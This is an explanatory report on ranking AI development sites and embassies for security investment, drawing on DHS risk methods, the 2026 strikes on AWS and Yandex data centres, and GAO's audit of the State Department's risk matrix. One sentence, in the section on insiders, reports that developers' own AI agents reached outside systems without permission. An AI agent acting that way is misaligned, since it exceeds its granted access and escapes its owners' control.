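# Ranking AI development sites for security investment by threat and vulnerability

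## What does it mean to rank sites by threat and vulnerability?

Ranking sites by threat and vulnerability is a way of deciding which places to protect first when there is not enough money to protect them all. Governments do it for embassies, dams and power stations, and large firms do it for their own premises. A site is any place that holds something worth protecting, such as a laboratory office, an embassy compound, or a data centre used to train or serve AI models. Analysts estimate how likely someone is to attack each site, how likely the attack is to work, and usually how bad the result would be. They combine these estimates into a number for each site and rank the sites by it. In theory, the highest-ranked sites then get money first.

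### The three factors

Much of the vocabulary comes from the US Department of Homeland Security. Its *National Infrastructure Protection Plan* (2009) gives the fullest official account of the method and covers the systems whose loss would most harm the country.

Threat is the likelihood that a capable attacker will try to harm or steal from a site in a given period. DHS estimates it from intent and capability. A group that hates a site but can't reach it and a powerful state with no interest in the site both add little threat. In ordinary speech, a threat is a person or a group ("the main threat is a foreign intelligence service"). The DHS *Risk Lexicon* (2010) uses that sense as its main definition and defines threat as a likelihood only for calculating risk.

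Vulnerability also has two meanings. In ordinary speech it is a weak point, such as a broken fence or a missing firewall, while in a calculation it is the likelihood that an attempted attack succeeds, given the protection in place. Because the calculation assumes an attempt, an unlocked shed that nobody wants to rob has a vulnerability close to 1 and a threat close to 0. An analyst who lowers the shed's vulnerability because nobody wants to rob it has counted the lack of interest twice.

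Consequence is the loss if the attempt succeeds. DHS sorts losses into four kinds: deaths and illness, economic damage, harm to public morale, and damage to the ability of government or industry to do its work. When a full assessment isn't feasible, DHS asks for at least the human losses and the most relevant direct economic ones. That minimum is a poor fit for the theft of an AI model. Copying model weights (the learned numbers that anyone can use to run a trained model) doesn't itself kill anyone, and the owner still has the original. Most of the harm, if there is any, comes later and may fall on other people. So an analyst has to state whether the consequence estimate covers the owner's loss or society's.

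All three estimates depend on the scenario. DHS asks "The risk of what?", and its example for terrorism specifies the size of the bomb and the vehicle that carries it. DHS also assumes reasonable worst-case conditions, since an intelligent attacker can strike when a target is weak and the damage would be greatest. A data centre's vulnerability to a truck bomb differs from its vulnerability to a bribed engineer, and so do the losses. A site therefore has several risks, and whoever ranks the sites must choose whether to add these up or use the largest. Two analysts can rank the same sites differently just because one was considering theft and the other sabotage.

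### From the factors to a score

The common formula multiplies the three:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

If threat is the probability of an attempted attack on a site in a given year, and vulnerability is the probability that an attempt succeeds, their product is the probability of a successful attack that year, assuming no more than one attempt. For example, a site with a 0.4 chance of an attempt and a 0.1 chance that an attempt succeeds has a 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 chance of a successful attack. Multiplying this by the average loss from a successful attack gives the expected loss per year. This matches the general notion of risk in *Definitions*, a training page from FEMA, the US disaster agency, which describes risk as the potential for an unwanted outcome as determined by its likelihood and consequences.

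DHS is more careful than many of the people who use the formula. In the 2009 plan it writes R = f(C,V,T): risk is *some* function of consequence, vulnerability and threat. It multiplies only in a fallback for cases where nobody can estimate the threat. The analyst then takes consequence times vulnerability, which DHS calls conditional risk, and works out how likely the attack would have to be to justify the spending. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) judged the three-factor breakdown a "philosophically suitable framework", which is approval of the breakdown and not of any particular numbers. (Multiplication has its critics, mainly because attackers may pick a site for its weakness, so that threat and vulnerability rise together.)

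A risk score is a number that combines threat, vulnerability and sometimes consequence so that analysts can compare sites. It need not be an expected loss. DHS defines it as the numerical result of a "semi-quantitative" method, a definition that IADC Lexicon's *Risk Score* reproduces in a glossary for the drilling industry. Such a method uses bins or scales in place of measured quantities. For example, an assessor might grade threat 4 out of 5, vulnerability 2 and consequence 5, and multiply them to get 40. That number has no meaning outside the method. DHS warns in the lexicon that results from one such method cannot be compared with results from another, so a ministry's 40 may not represent the same risk as a cloud company's 40. A score also describes a site only at the time of the assessment, and may change at the next one if, for example, the site has installed cameras.

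### Two invented sites

Suppose one owner has two sites. X is a well-guarded laboratory that many attackers would like to get into. Y is a lightly guarded data centre that few of them have heard of. Consequence is measured in the same arbitrary units of loss for both sites.

| Measure | Site X | Site Y | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0.4 | 0.1 | X |
| Vulnerability | 0.1 | 0.6 | Y |
| Threat × vulnerability | 0.04 | 0.06 | Y |
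| Consequence | 10 | 3 | X |
| Threat × vulnerability × consequence | 0.40 | 0.18 | X |
| Cost of halving vulnerability (millions) | 10 | 1 | X |
| Risk removed by halving it | 0.20 | 0.09 | X |
| Risk removed per million | 0.02 | 0.09 | Y |

Whether site X or site Y ranks first depends on the rule used. Ranking by threat alone puts X first. Multiplying threat by vulnerability puts Y first, because a successful attack is more likely there. Including consequence as well puts X first again, with more than twice the risk of Y. Ranking by how much risk the same spending would remove puts Y first, because a million spent on upgrades there removes four and a half times as much risk as a million spent at X. "Ranked by risk" could describe more than one of these orders, so a ranking is of little use without the rule that produced it.

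The threat figures are the least certain estimates, and the DHS fallback leaves them out. It ranks the sites by conditional risk, which is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 at X and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 at Y, so Y ranks first. By full risk, X ranks first if an attempt at X is more than 1.8 times as likely as an attempt at Y. An analyst who could not defend the figure 0.4 might still be able to defend the claim that an attempt at X is at least twice as likely, which is enough to rank X first.

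The ranking can also reverse depending on whose loss is counted. Suppose that the loss of 10 at X is the loss to society, of which the owner would bear only 4, while the owner would bear the whole loss at Y. The owner then scores X at 0.16, below Y's 0.18, and protects Y first. The government counts the loss to society, so it wants X protected first, even though it agrees with the owner on every other estimate.

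### A list, a standard and a budget

A ranked list puts sites in order of priority, usually by risk score. An official can learn from it which site comes first, but not how much protection is enough or how much to spend on the first site before moving on to the next.

Setting a minimum calls for a graded standard, which is a rule that assigns each site to a class and requires the same minimum protection of every site in that class. For example, a rule might require sites with a consequence of 5 or more to keep vulnerability at or below 0.2, and all other sites to keep it at or below 0.4. X, at 0.1, already complies. Y, at 0.6, does not, so its owner must spend the million that brings it down to 0.3. An inspector can enforce this rule without estimating threat, which is a large practical advantage. The drawback is that the rule also ignores cost, so it may demand the same minimum from two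 sites even if meeting it costs ten times as much at one as at the other. The think tank RAND has five security levels for protecting model weights, SL1 to SL5, which would become a graded standard only once somebody assigned sites to levels and made the levels compulsory.

Real schemes blur these categories. In the programme that DHS described in 2009, officials sorted nationally important assets into two tiers by consequence alone, with the top tier kept for those whose loss could do damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina or the attacks of September 11. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) puts the size of the list at 1,404 assets in May 2021, of which 88 were in the top class. DHS used the tiers to help decide who was eligible for certain grants and to direct assessments and training. Membership of a tier gave no order within it and reflected neither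 how likely an attack was nor how likely it was to work. (The US State Department's risk matrix for its embassies comes closer to a ranked list in the strict sense.)

To divide the available money among sites, the owner needs to know the marginal benefit at each one, which is how much the next unit of money spent there would reduce expected loss. In its 2009 plan, DHS separates finding the highest risks from finding the actions that remove the most risk for a given investment.

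Marginal benefit usually falls as spending rises. Suppose that each halving of vulnerability at Y costs another million. The first million removes 0.09, the second 0.045 and the third 0.0225, all better than the 0.02 per million at X. The fourth would remove only about 0.011. So an owner with 13 million puts three into Y and ten into X, a split that ranking the two sites would not have shown. The best choice can also change when a project can't be partly funded. If the owner has exactly 10 million and the upgrade at X is all or nothing, the best purchase is the one at X, because it removes 0.20 and the entire risk at Y is only 0.18.

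Timing can also change the order. DHS generally considers it cheaper to build security into a facility than to add it later, which is a reason to fund a site still being designed ahead of its place in the ranking. The estimates may also change once the owner starts spending, because attackers may respond to protection by changing their plans. DHS calls this "threat shifting" and gives the example of barriers around only one of several neighbouring government buildings.

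### Fences and firewalls

Physical and cyber protection compete for the same money because both reduce vulnerability, the chance that an attack succeeds by whatever route the attacker takes. DHS counts physical, cyber and human weaknesses as sources of vulnerability, and gives untrained guards as its example of a human weakness. Someone who wants a copy of a model does not much care whether it leaves over the network, on a stolen drive or with an employee's help.

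Suppose an attacker has a 0.6 chance of getting into Y over the network and a 0.2 chance through the front door, and takes the easier route. Y's vulnerability is then 0.6, and a better fence that cuts the front-door chance to 0.1 doesn't change it. Spending on network security lowers Y's vulnerability until the network chance also reaches 0.2. After that, the firm has to secure both routes better to lower it further. A firm that gives its guards and its network engineers separate budgets, each with its own ranked list, can easily end up paying for a fence that doesn't make the site less vulnerable.

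Dividing responsibility for security can also hide attacks. In *Changing hybrid threat to data centres*, Barnett and Wilson give the example of a compromised contractor account, an unexplained drone and scouting around the supporting infrastructure. These may be unrelated, or they may be stages of one operation, which the cyber, physical and facilities teams may miss if each looks only at its own part. Barnett and Wilson work for a consultancy that sells security services, but their point holds regardless. In Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, a police veteran worries that talk of cybersecurity crowds out basic questions about physical security and emergency response. Neither piece contains figures on how operators split their spending. Some purchases also count as both physical and cyber security. An electronic door lock is a physical barrier,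 for example, but DHS lists access control systems as cyber infrastructure.

### Why AI sites, and why now

The problem has become practical for AI sites only recently. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, reports that US operators' spending on physical assets rose 40% between 2022 and 2024, with hundreds of billions of dollars a year to follow, and describes the resulting data centres as tempting targets for China and Russia. Attacks on data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine have made the physical danger hard to dismiss, and Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, describes them as a new front in war. There are still no agreed rules for protecting AI sites. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, frontier laboratories and operators must either treat their facilities as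 ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls. NIST, the US standards agency, has so far produced only a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). In August 2026 Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reported a call for the US government to name AI as critical infrastructure, the formal status that brings vital systems into its protection programmes. Lobbyists were still pressing for this in November, as Boguslaw (2026) reported in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*. No public list that ranks AI sites by risk has come to light. The list of prioritised infrastructure that Congress requires from DHS is classified, according to the Congressional Research Service, so AI data centres could already be on it without outsiders knowing.

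## Which AI sites might need protection, and from whom?

A list of AI sites might include places as different as an office where researchers write code and an electrical substation that holds no information but keeps a data centre running. To score them, an analyst has to know what each site holds and what an attacker could want with it.

### What each kind of site holds

| Kind of site | What it holds | Attack that probably matters most |
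|---|---|---|
| Research office | Algorithmic insights; staff accounts that may reach the weights | Theft, often with an insider's help |
| Training data centre | Unreleased weights; large numbers of scarce chips | Theft of the weights, or destruction of the chips |
| Serving data centre | Copies of finished weights; running services | Theft of the weights |
| Rented cloud region | Many customers' services and data, sometimes including weights | Physical attack, or any other long outage |
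| Power and cooling | Nothing worth copying | Sabotage, or an interruption to supply |

The last column is a judgement based on what the sites hold, because nobody has published a count of attacks by type of site that could be used instead.

Weights and algorithmic insights (the methods and know-how behind a model) need different protection. IAPS points out that the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so nobody can memorise them. A thief has to move a very large file, which gives the owner a chance to notice. An idea for training a model more cheaply may fit in a sentence, and guards can't stop an employee from taking it to a rival. Better security at data centres would therefore protect weights more than insights.

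A developer that serves a model to the public may keep copies of its weights at several sites. Extra copies protect the service, which fails only if every site fails, but they also give a thief more places to try. If each site has a 0.1 chance per year of a theft and a 0.1 chance of a long outage, and all these events are independent, then with two sites the yearly chance that someone steals the weights is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and the chance that both sites have an outage is 0.1² = 0.01. A third site raises the chance of theft to 0.271 and lowers the chance that every site has an outage to 0.001. Once a thief has the weights from one site, stealing them again from another adds little harm, so an analyst who assigns the full value of the weights to each site counts the same loss several times.

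Chips are themselves a target for attackers. The law firm WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) lists them among the reasons foreign adversaries are interested in US data centres, because export controls are meant to keep the most advanced chips out of adversaries' hands. It also warns about the systems that run a building. In October 2026 attackers got into the refrigeration controllers of hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature, forcing the affected shops to throw stock away. Data centres also rely on cooling equipment and building-management software, but the supermarket case doesn't show that theirs would be as easy to reach.

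Some attacks begin before a site opens. IAPS describes adversaries tampering with chips, cables, cooling or power equipment on the way to the site. Fences don't prevent this tampering, and the owner may not be able to tell which of its sites received the altered part.

### Thieves, saboteurs and insiders

Theft, sabotage, physical attack, insider action and disruption of supply are convenient but overlapping headings for threats. Theft and sabotage are an attacker's aims, while a drone or a bribed employee is a means of achieving them. An analyst who scores theft and insider action separately will count an engineer who copies the weights under both. It is safer to score each combination of aim and means once, such as "theft of weights by an employee" or "destruction of chips by drone".

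An attacker's aim affects what the site's owner sees, because a spy usually wants the site to keep running normally, while a wartime enemy wants it to stop. IAPS notes that Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed hidden in important US networks for months or years. According to WilmerHale, US agencies warn that state-sponsored intruders are positioning themselves in critical infrastructure networks so that they can disrupt that infrastructure in a later crisis. Until then, the owner may be unable to tell such an intruder from a spy.

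Little is publicly known about thefts and breaches at AI firms. In 2023 someone breached OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. IAPS calls the breach significant and reports that OpenAI decided not to notify the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no connection to a foreign government. That judgement may well have been right, but a company can find it hard to rule out a foreign government's involvement from its own evidence. Most AI companies have no duty to report incidents, so outsiders may never get the chance to check.

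In January 2026 a US federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors had accused him of copying more than 500 confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account over about a year, while he secretly worked with companies in China. Secrets about one kind of site, in this case data centres, can therefore be stolen through another. Ding had legitimate access to the files through his job, which limits how much a stronger perimeter could have helped.

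Danger from inside a site can come from AI agents as well as disloyal employees. In 2026, developers' own agents reached outside systems without permission, so an attack can start at the site the owner is trying to protect.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The physical attacks of 2026 are much better documented. On 1 March Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and one exploded near the third, in Bahrain. The sites suffered structural damage and lost power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further harm. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports disruption at several large UAE banks and at the ride-hailing firm Careem. It cites the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, for the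 claim that this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers.

AWS groups its data centres into 39 regions and splits each region into at least three "availability zones", which have their own power and cooling. WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), an Associated Press story, explains that the zones in a region are physically separate but within 100 kilometres of one another, so that data can pass between them quickly. If a fire or a power cut closes one zone, the others take over its work, but AWS had not prepared for the loss of two zones in the same region. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE on the same day. In Bahrain they disabled one zone in March, a second failed in April, and the whole region went offline.

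The full extent of the damage took months to emerge. In the first days of March, the Associated Press described the disruption as localised and limited. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that AWS acknowledged on 15 September that it could not recover customers' data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had moved their work elsewhere by then. An analyst who scored consequence from the first week's news would have set it too low, but assuming that every customer had lost everything would have been a larger error.

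Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because AWS ran US military work there. AWS declined to comment on the claim. If the claim was true, a bank or hospital in the same region was in danger because of another customer, and an AI developer renting computing there would be too. An analyst who looked only at the developer's conduct and the value of its model would miss part of the threat, and the developer itself might not know who the other customers were.

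Guards, fences and cameras keep out intruders but are not meant to stop missiles. The UAE has begun to consider more expensive remedies. The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, which carries a Reuters report, describes a revision to the plans for a major AI data-centre project that could spread it across several sites, put parts of it underground and make the buildings blast-resistant.

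### Kyiv, Sasovo and the other Russian sites

In the autumn, data centres became regular targets in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, mentions earlier attacks, including a strike on a large data centre in Kyiv in July 2026 and a cyberattack in January 2024 on a facility that served several Ukrainian state-owned companies. From 23 September, Russia systematically attacked data centres in Kyiv. By 8 October it had damaged or destroyed sites belonging to at least eight companies and disrupted internet service for more than 100,000 households, according to *Украйна започна атаки срещу центрове за данни в Русия* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

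On 8 October Ukrainian drones hit a data centre in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, that belongs to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. It housed two of the three supercomputers that Yandex used to develop its AI model. Drones struck a second Yandex site in Kaluga the next day and a third in Vladimir on 11 October. They then hit a data centre of the state bank Sberbank on 14 October and one serving the social network VKontakte on 18 October.

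Yandex's Sasovo data centre stands in the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies the Russian arms industry, and The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* left open which of the two the drones were aimed at. President Zelensky's statements largely settled the question. *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (Reuters, 2026) quotes him the same day on responding "in mirror-like fashion", and a day later he confirmed the attack on Kaluga. Retaliation makes threat hard to estimate from a site's merits, because attacks on data centres in Russia became more likely as Russia attacked data centres in Kyiv.

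Payments, taxi orders and online shopping failed across Russia, and some courts reportedly postponed hearings. Yandex restored most of its key cloud services within days by using its other data centres. The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that in November Yandex said it had recovered about 97% of the affected cloud customers' data and permanently lost the rest. The newspaper *Kommersant* expected full repairs to take up to six months.

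The damage to Russian AI is less clear. Yandex declined to say whether the supercomputers at Sasovo had survived, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack*. Most published claims about them are outsiders' opinions. The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*, another Associated Press story, quotes the head of an internet-freedom group who doubts that anything inside survived the fire intact, and an expert who expects Yandex to struggle to replace its American-designed chips quickly. A long setback is plausible, because satellite images showed serious damage to the buildings and sanctions restrict the supply of chips. If it happens, the chip shortage will have mattered more than the price of the building, and an analyst who scored consequence by replacement cost would have missed most of the harm.

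### How concentrated the computing is

The harm one successful attack can do depends on how much computing is in one place. According to The Moscow Times' figures, the sites Ukraine hit in October held roughly 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity. That figure covers ordinary computing such as email and online shops, and it understates the effect on AI. Yandex had two of its three supercomputers in a single building complex, including the most powerful, which ranked 19th in the world. A country can spread its general computing over many sites and still have most of a leading developer's training capacity in one place.

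Training a frontier model takes a cluster of chips working closely together, which IAPS puts at hundreds of thousands of chips. A developer that split such a cluster among distant sites would lose some speed or pay for much better connections between them. National rules can concentrate computing further. Russia requires companies to store data inside the country, whereas Ukraine moved critical data to servers in allied states, which the Associated Press credits with limiting the harm from Russian attacks.

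Spreading sites around helps less if an attacker can reach them all. Yandex had rehearsed the loss of one data centre and then had three hit in four days. In the invented example above, three sites each had an independent 0.1 chance of an outage in a year, so the chance of all three failing in the same year was 0.001. If the outages come instead from a single campaign that would hit all three, and that campaign has a 0.1 chance of happening, the chance of all three failing is 0.1, a hundred times higher. For most owners the real figure lies between the two, and depends on whether the sites face the same attacker and rely on the same air defences.

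### What the record can say about frequency

An analyst filling in the threat column of a ranking would want to divide the number of attempted attacks by the number of sites and the number of years. Even the number of sites is hard to establish. AWS doesn't normally disclose how many data centres it has, and journalists disagree about how many Yandex has. Reuters counts five, while Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, counts six.

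The number of attacks is even harder to estimate, because some kinds are more likely to become known than others. The Sasovo fire appeared on NASA's satellite fire maps within hours, but a competent thief copies the weights and leaves the originals in place, so the owner may never find out. Suppose that fifty sites report no theft of weights over four years, or 200 site-years. If owners discover and disclose every theft, the true rate is probably below 1.5% per site per year, because at a higher rate there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no thefts in 200 site-years. If they discover and disclose only a quarter of thefts, the same record is compatible with a rate of 6%. An analyst who doesn't know what share of thefts is discovered and disclosed can therefore learn very little from a lack of reports.

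The risk of physical attack is hard to estimate because attacks come in bursts. The strikes of 2026 all took place in wars, and five of them hit Russian data centres within eleven days. Suppose a country has a 0.02 chance of war in any year, and a war would give each of an owner's ten sites there a 0.5 chance of being struck. The average is 0.01 strikes per site per year, the same as for ten sites that each face an unrelated 0.01 chance. But the owner would lose about five sites in the year of the war, and none in most other years. Data on past attacks can help the owner estimate how often an enemy strikes data centres once a war has begun. The owner needs other evidence to estimate the chance of war itself, which may matter more for a site in a country at peace than anything the owner knows about the building.

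## How does the US State Department rank its embassies by risk?

The State Department has a longer record of attacks to learn from than any owner of AI sites. It counted 336 attacks on US personnel and facilities abroad between 1998 and 2013, according to *Diplomatic Security* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. That count leaves out more than 200 rocket, mortar and similar attacks in Iraq. The department had 275 posts (embassies, consulates and missions), so the average was about 0.08 attacks per post per year. A post in a war zone is in far more danger than one in a quiet capital, so the average doesn't help decide which embassy to rebuild first. The department therefore scores and ranks its sites.

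GAO studied the ranking after the attack on the US mission in Benghazi, Libya, in September 2012. Its auditors questioned staff at 16 posts, checked 43 buildings at ten of them against the security standards, and reviewed the September 2013 ranking. They picked the ten from the 50 posts the department considered most dangerous and left out posts with new embassy compounds, so the failure rates they found don't apply to embassies in general.

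The State Department's Bureau of Diplomatic Security assesses threats and vulnerabilities and produces the ranking. The department's Bureau of Overseas Buildings Operations (the buildings bureau) keeps the property records and uses the ranking to plan construction.

### From 1,600 buildings to 400 entries

The buildings bureau has a database of more than 20,000 properties, including tool sheds and gazebos. About 1,600 are work facilities, which means offices and warehouses. Diplomatic Security merges all the work facilities in an embassy or consulate compound into one entry. Offices outside a compound get their own entries. The department ranks the resulting list of about 400 entries.

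Merging the buildings in a compound into one entry makes sense when the threat is a car bomb or a mob at the gate, because the buildings share a wall and guards. But the two bureaus categorized buildings differently, so the official who made the list had to improvise. Where several US agencies rented space in one office block, the official listed each tenancy separately at some posts and combined them at others. If the score rises with the number of staff, an office block with 60 desks looks less important when it is listed as three entries of 20.

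Some workplaces may never be ranked. The database leaves out host-government buildings where US agencies work, such as certain laboratories. GAO also found several warehouses that contained offices, and the two bureaus disagreed about how many desks a warehouse could have before it had to meet the stricter standards for offices. An office recorded as a warehouse could be left out of the ranking and not held to those standards.

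### The threat list and the building surveys

Every year Diplomatic Security publishes the Security Environment Threat List, which rates each post low, medium, high or critical for six types of threat. Four of the types are public, namely political violence, terrorism, residential crime and non-residential crime. The other two are classified. Officials at each post fill in a questionnaire about local conditions, then work with headquarters to revise and finalize the ratings.

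The department defines the levels by their impact on American diplomats, from "minor" at the bottom to "grave" at the top. An official who followed that wording could rate a rare but devastating attack as critical, which would mix consequence into the threat figure. Each rating also covers a whole post, so an embassy and a rented office across town get the same level, and officials can't use the threat list to choose between them.

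Threat levels also determine how much protection a building must have. The Overseas Security Policy Board, which includes about 20 US agencies, sets minimum standards based on the type of building, its age and the threat level at the post. The main requirements are a setback of 100 feet between the building and the perimeter wall, walls that are hard to climb, barriers against vehicles, a hardened exterior, controlled entrances and a safe place to hide during an attack. These graded standards are rather coarse, since two posts with the same threat level must meet the same requirements even if only one has a host government able to protect it.

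The department next checks how well each building meets the standards. At each post, a Diplomatic Security agent known as the regional security officer is supposed to inspect every work facility at least once every three years. GAO asked for the surveys of 50 facilities at 14 posts, and Diplomatic Security couldn't provide a current one for 18 of the facilities. Four surveys were out of date, and it couldn't supply the other 14. One officer didn't know how to determine a reinforced door's level of protection.

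Headquarters couldn't easily search or compare the surveys because each was a separate document. Officials told GAO that they were not using the information in a meaningful way. It is therefore unclear how much, if at all, the ranking's compliance ratings were based on inspections.

Even a careful survey can miss a weakness if the standards are out of date. After militants attacked the US consulate in Jeddah in December 2004, the buildings bureau began adding mantraps (fenced enclosures that stop people from slipping in while guards check a vehicle) to new embassies. The board did not approve a standard for mantraps until 2010. Before then, an embassy without one could meet every standard and still lack a protection that the department already thought worth paying for.

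### Eight factors

Diplomatic Security combines the property, threat and vulnerability data in what it calls a risk matrix, which gives each site an overall score based on eight factors. GAO names the following inputs, which come to eight if each counts separately, but it doesn't say outright that these are the eight the department scored.

| Input | Source | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
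| Political violence level | Yearly threat list | Threat |
| Terrorism level | Yearly threat list | Threat |
| Host government's willingness to protect the site | Diplomatic Security's rating | Vulnerability |
| Host government's ability to protect it | Diplomatic Security's rating | Vulnerability |
| Setback distance | Diplomatic Security's assessment | Vulnerability |
| Compliance with the standards | Diplomatic Security's assessment | Vulnerability |
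| Number of desks | Yearly staffing study | Consequence |
| Share of desks outside the compound | Yearly staffing study | Vulnerability |

The last column is an interpretation. Willingness and ability to protect a site could also affect threat, for example if attackers avoid countries with effective police. GAO doesn't give the weight of each factor or the formula, so an outsider can't recalculate the ranking.

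The only measure of consequence among these inputs is the number of desk staff. That count leaves out guards, gardeners and cleaners, even though guards may be the first people an attacker meets. Nothing in the public list reflects the value of secrets or equipment at a site. That may be acceptable for a programme meant to save lives, but a similar matrix for AI sites would give a very low consequence score to a data centre that holds model weights but has few employees.

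The department avoided counting setback twice by scoring it separately and leaving it out of the compliance rating. The threat level may still be counted twice, because the standards become stricter as it rises. If the compliance rating reflects those stricter standards, a higher threat level could raise a site's risk score both directly and through a worse compliance rating, even if the building hasn't changed.

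Officials have also changed the factors over time. In 2010 the buildings bureau asked Diplomatic Security to include the share of desks outside the compound. After the attacks of September 2012, Diplomatic Security split its single score for the host government's willingness and ability into two scores to give them more emphasis. If every factor had equal weight, this would have doubled the host government's influence on the ranking. Such changes could move a site up or down between editions of the matrix even if nothing at the site had changed.

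Diplomatic Security normally updates the matrix once a year. The buildings bureau uses it to schedule which posts should get construction contracts over the next five years, considering whether land and building permits are available. People still choose the projects; under the State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (2005), the department's regional bureaus selected them at an annual "Top 80" meeting. The ranking also guides smaller upgrades, such as stronger doors and windows, at sites that are waiting for replacement or will never be replaced.

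### Errors in the data

GAO compared 65 property records from eight posts with what its auditors learned there, and found nine errors. Most seem to have come from one post, where the database listed eight facilities outside the compound, but three were in other cities and three were residential garages. The average error rate of 14% is therefore a poor estimate for any one post, whose records may be nearly perfect or mostly wrong.

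The risk matrix also had missing and incorrect data. For some sites, officials had not entered the threat level, the setback distance or the number of desks. For several posts, they had recorded the wrong share of desks outside the compound, sometimes overstating it. Two posts had moved into new embassy compounds, but the matrix still described the old ones. GAO checked part of the matrix and also found that Diplomatic Security had mistakenly left out several rented offices.

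One missing score can drop a site off the priority list. Suppose officials score each of the eight factors from 0 to 10, where 10 is the most dangerous, and add up the scores. Site P totals 54, including 9 for its very short setback, and site Q totals 49. If nobody enters P's setback score and the spreadsheet treats the blank as a zero, P's total falls to 45 and Q ranks above it. If the scores of all 400 sites are spread evenly over a range of 40 points, there are ten sites at each point, so a site that loses nine points drops about 90 places. It could fall from 20th to 110th, and so off a list of 80 priorities.

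The result depends on how the analyst handles the blank. Averaging the seven known factors gives P about 6.4, which keeps it ahead of Q, whose eight factors average about 6.1. Filling the blank with the worst possible value gives P a total of 55, one point too high. If the formula multiplied the factors, counting the blank as zero would send P to the bottom of the list. GAO warns that missing data could skew scores, but doesn't report how the department's formula handled blanks. An analyst can at least calculate a site's rank using the best and then the worst possible value. If the site makes the list of priorities both times, the analyst doesn't need to wait for the missing figure.

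GAO judged the matrix reliable enough to give a broad picture of risk across all sites, but warned that errors might affect individual scores. About a quarter of the sites had compliance scores in the bottom half of the scale, which GAO treated as a rough indication of how widespread the problem was. Choosing which embassy to replace next requires more accurate scores, because it depends on comparing individual sites.

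### Waivers for sites that fall short

Most of the department's buildings predate its current standards or were bought or rented from someone else. None of the 43 buildings GAO checked met every standard that applied to it. The department can't close them all, so it lets posts apply for permission to keep using them.

The two kinds of permission are waivers and exceptions. A waiver covers the two main rules in a 1999 law that Congress passed after the bombings of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Those rules require a 100-foot setback and require all US government staff at a post to work on the same site. An exception covers the board's other standards. The Secretary of State must approve waivers for most embassy and consulate buildings, while the head of Diplomatic Security decides the rest. An application usually describes what the post will do to reduce the danger, such as adding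 extra vehicle barriers outside the wall of a building that is too close to the street.

By 2014 Diplomatic Security had processed more than 400 setback waivers, about 300 waivers of the single-site rule and about 280 packages of exceptions. Congress had expected waivers to be infrequent. Of the 43 buildings, 18 lacked required exceptions and three lacked required waivers. GAO also reviewed 32 packages of approved waivers and exceptions and found problems with 15. In eight cases staff had moved in before the post applied, and in four the paperwork was wrong or incomplete. In the other three the post had not carried out the protective measures that were a condition of approval.

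In one of the four cases, the department had approved a medical unit for a reinforced container that could resist forced entry for 60 minutes, but GAO's auditors found the unit in an ordinary residential building. A ranking based on the paperwork would have made the site look safer than it was.

Approvals also stayed in force after the conditions behind them had changed. One post received exceptions when its political violence level was low, and nobody reconsidered them after the level rose to high. At another, an agency got permission to use hotel rooms as offices although two other US agencies already worked in the hotel. The additional staff made the hotel a more attractive target, but officials didn't review the earlier approvals. Buildings that the department called temporary could remain in use for years without review. According to an independent panel set up after the Benghazi attack,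 the department had labelled some missions, including the one in Benghazi, in ways that exempted them from the standards.

### The high-threat list after Benghazi

After the Benghazi attack killed four US officials, including the ambassador, the department sent teams of security agents and military officers to 19 dangerous posts. The teams looked for any weakness instead of checking buildings against the standards, and often recommended more than the standards required. Work began immediately at five posts. The department postponed planned security projects at other posts to focus on these, so it could change the order of work after an attack without waiting for the next edition of the matrix.

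Diplomatic Security also created a High Threat Programs Directorate to give the most dangerous posts extra attention, and a new list to decide which posts the directorate would cover. This list ranks whole posts, while the risk matrix ranks compounds and separate offices. In 2014 the directorate was responsible for 27 posts in 20 countries, plus two where operations were suspended. The department planned to review the list every year and whenever circumstances required.

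The two lists share many of their criteria and much of their data. An incorrect staffing figure could therefore lower a post's rank on both, so the second list is not an independent check on the first. The arrangement outlasted the immediate response to Benghazi. A later audit by the State Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) describes one directorate reviewing security at high-threat posts and another reviewing it at all other posts.

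### What became of GAO's recommendations

GAO made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed with 12. It took no position on the one about temporary buildings, because it could not promise time limits that depended on host governments and the supply of land. By October 2016, GAO counted only three of the 13 as implemented: a definition of when a warehouse becomes an office, a procedure for cross-checking the data in the risk matrix, and electronic copies of waivers and exceptions. GAO (2017) reported that, as of August 2017, 24 of its 27 open priority recommendations to the department concerned diplomatic security.

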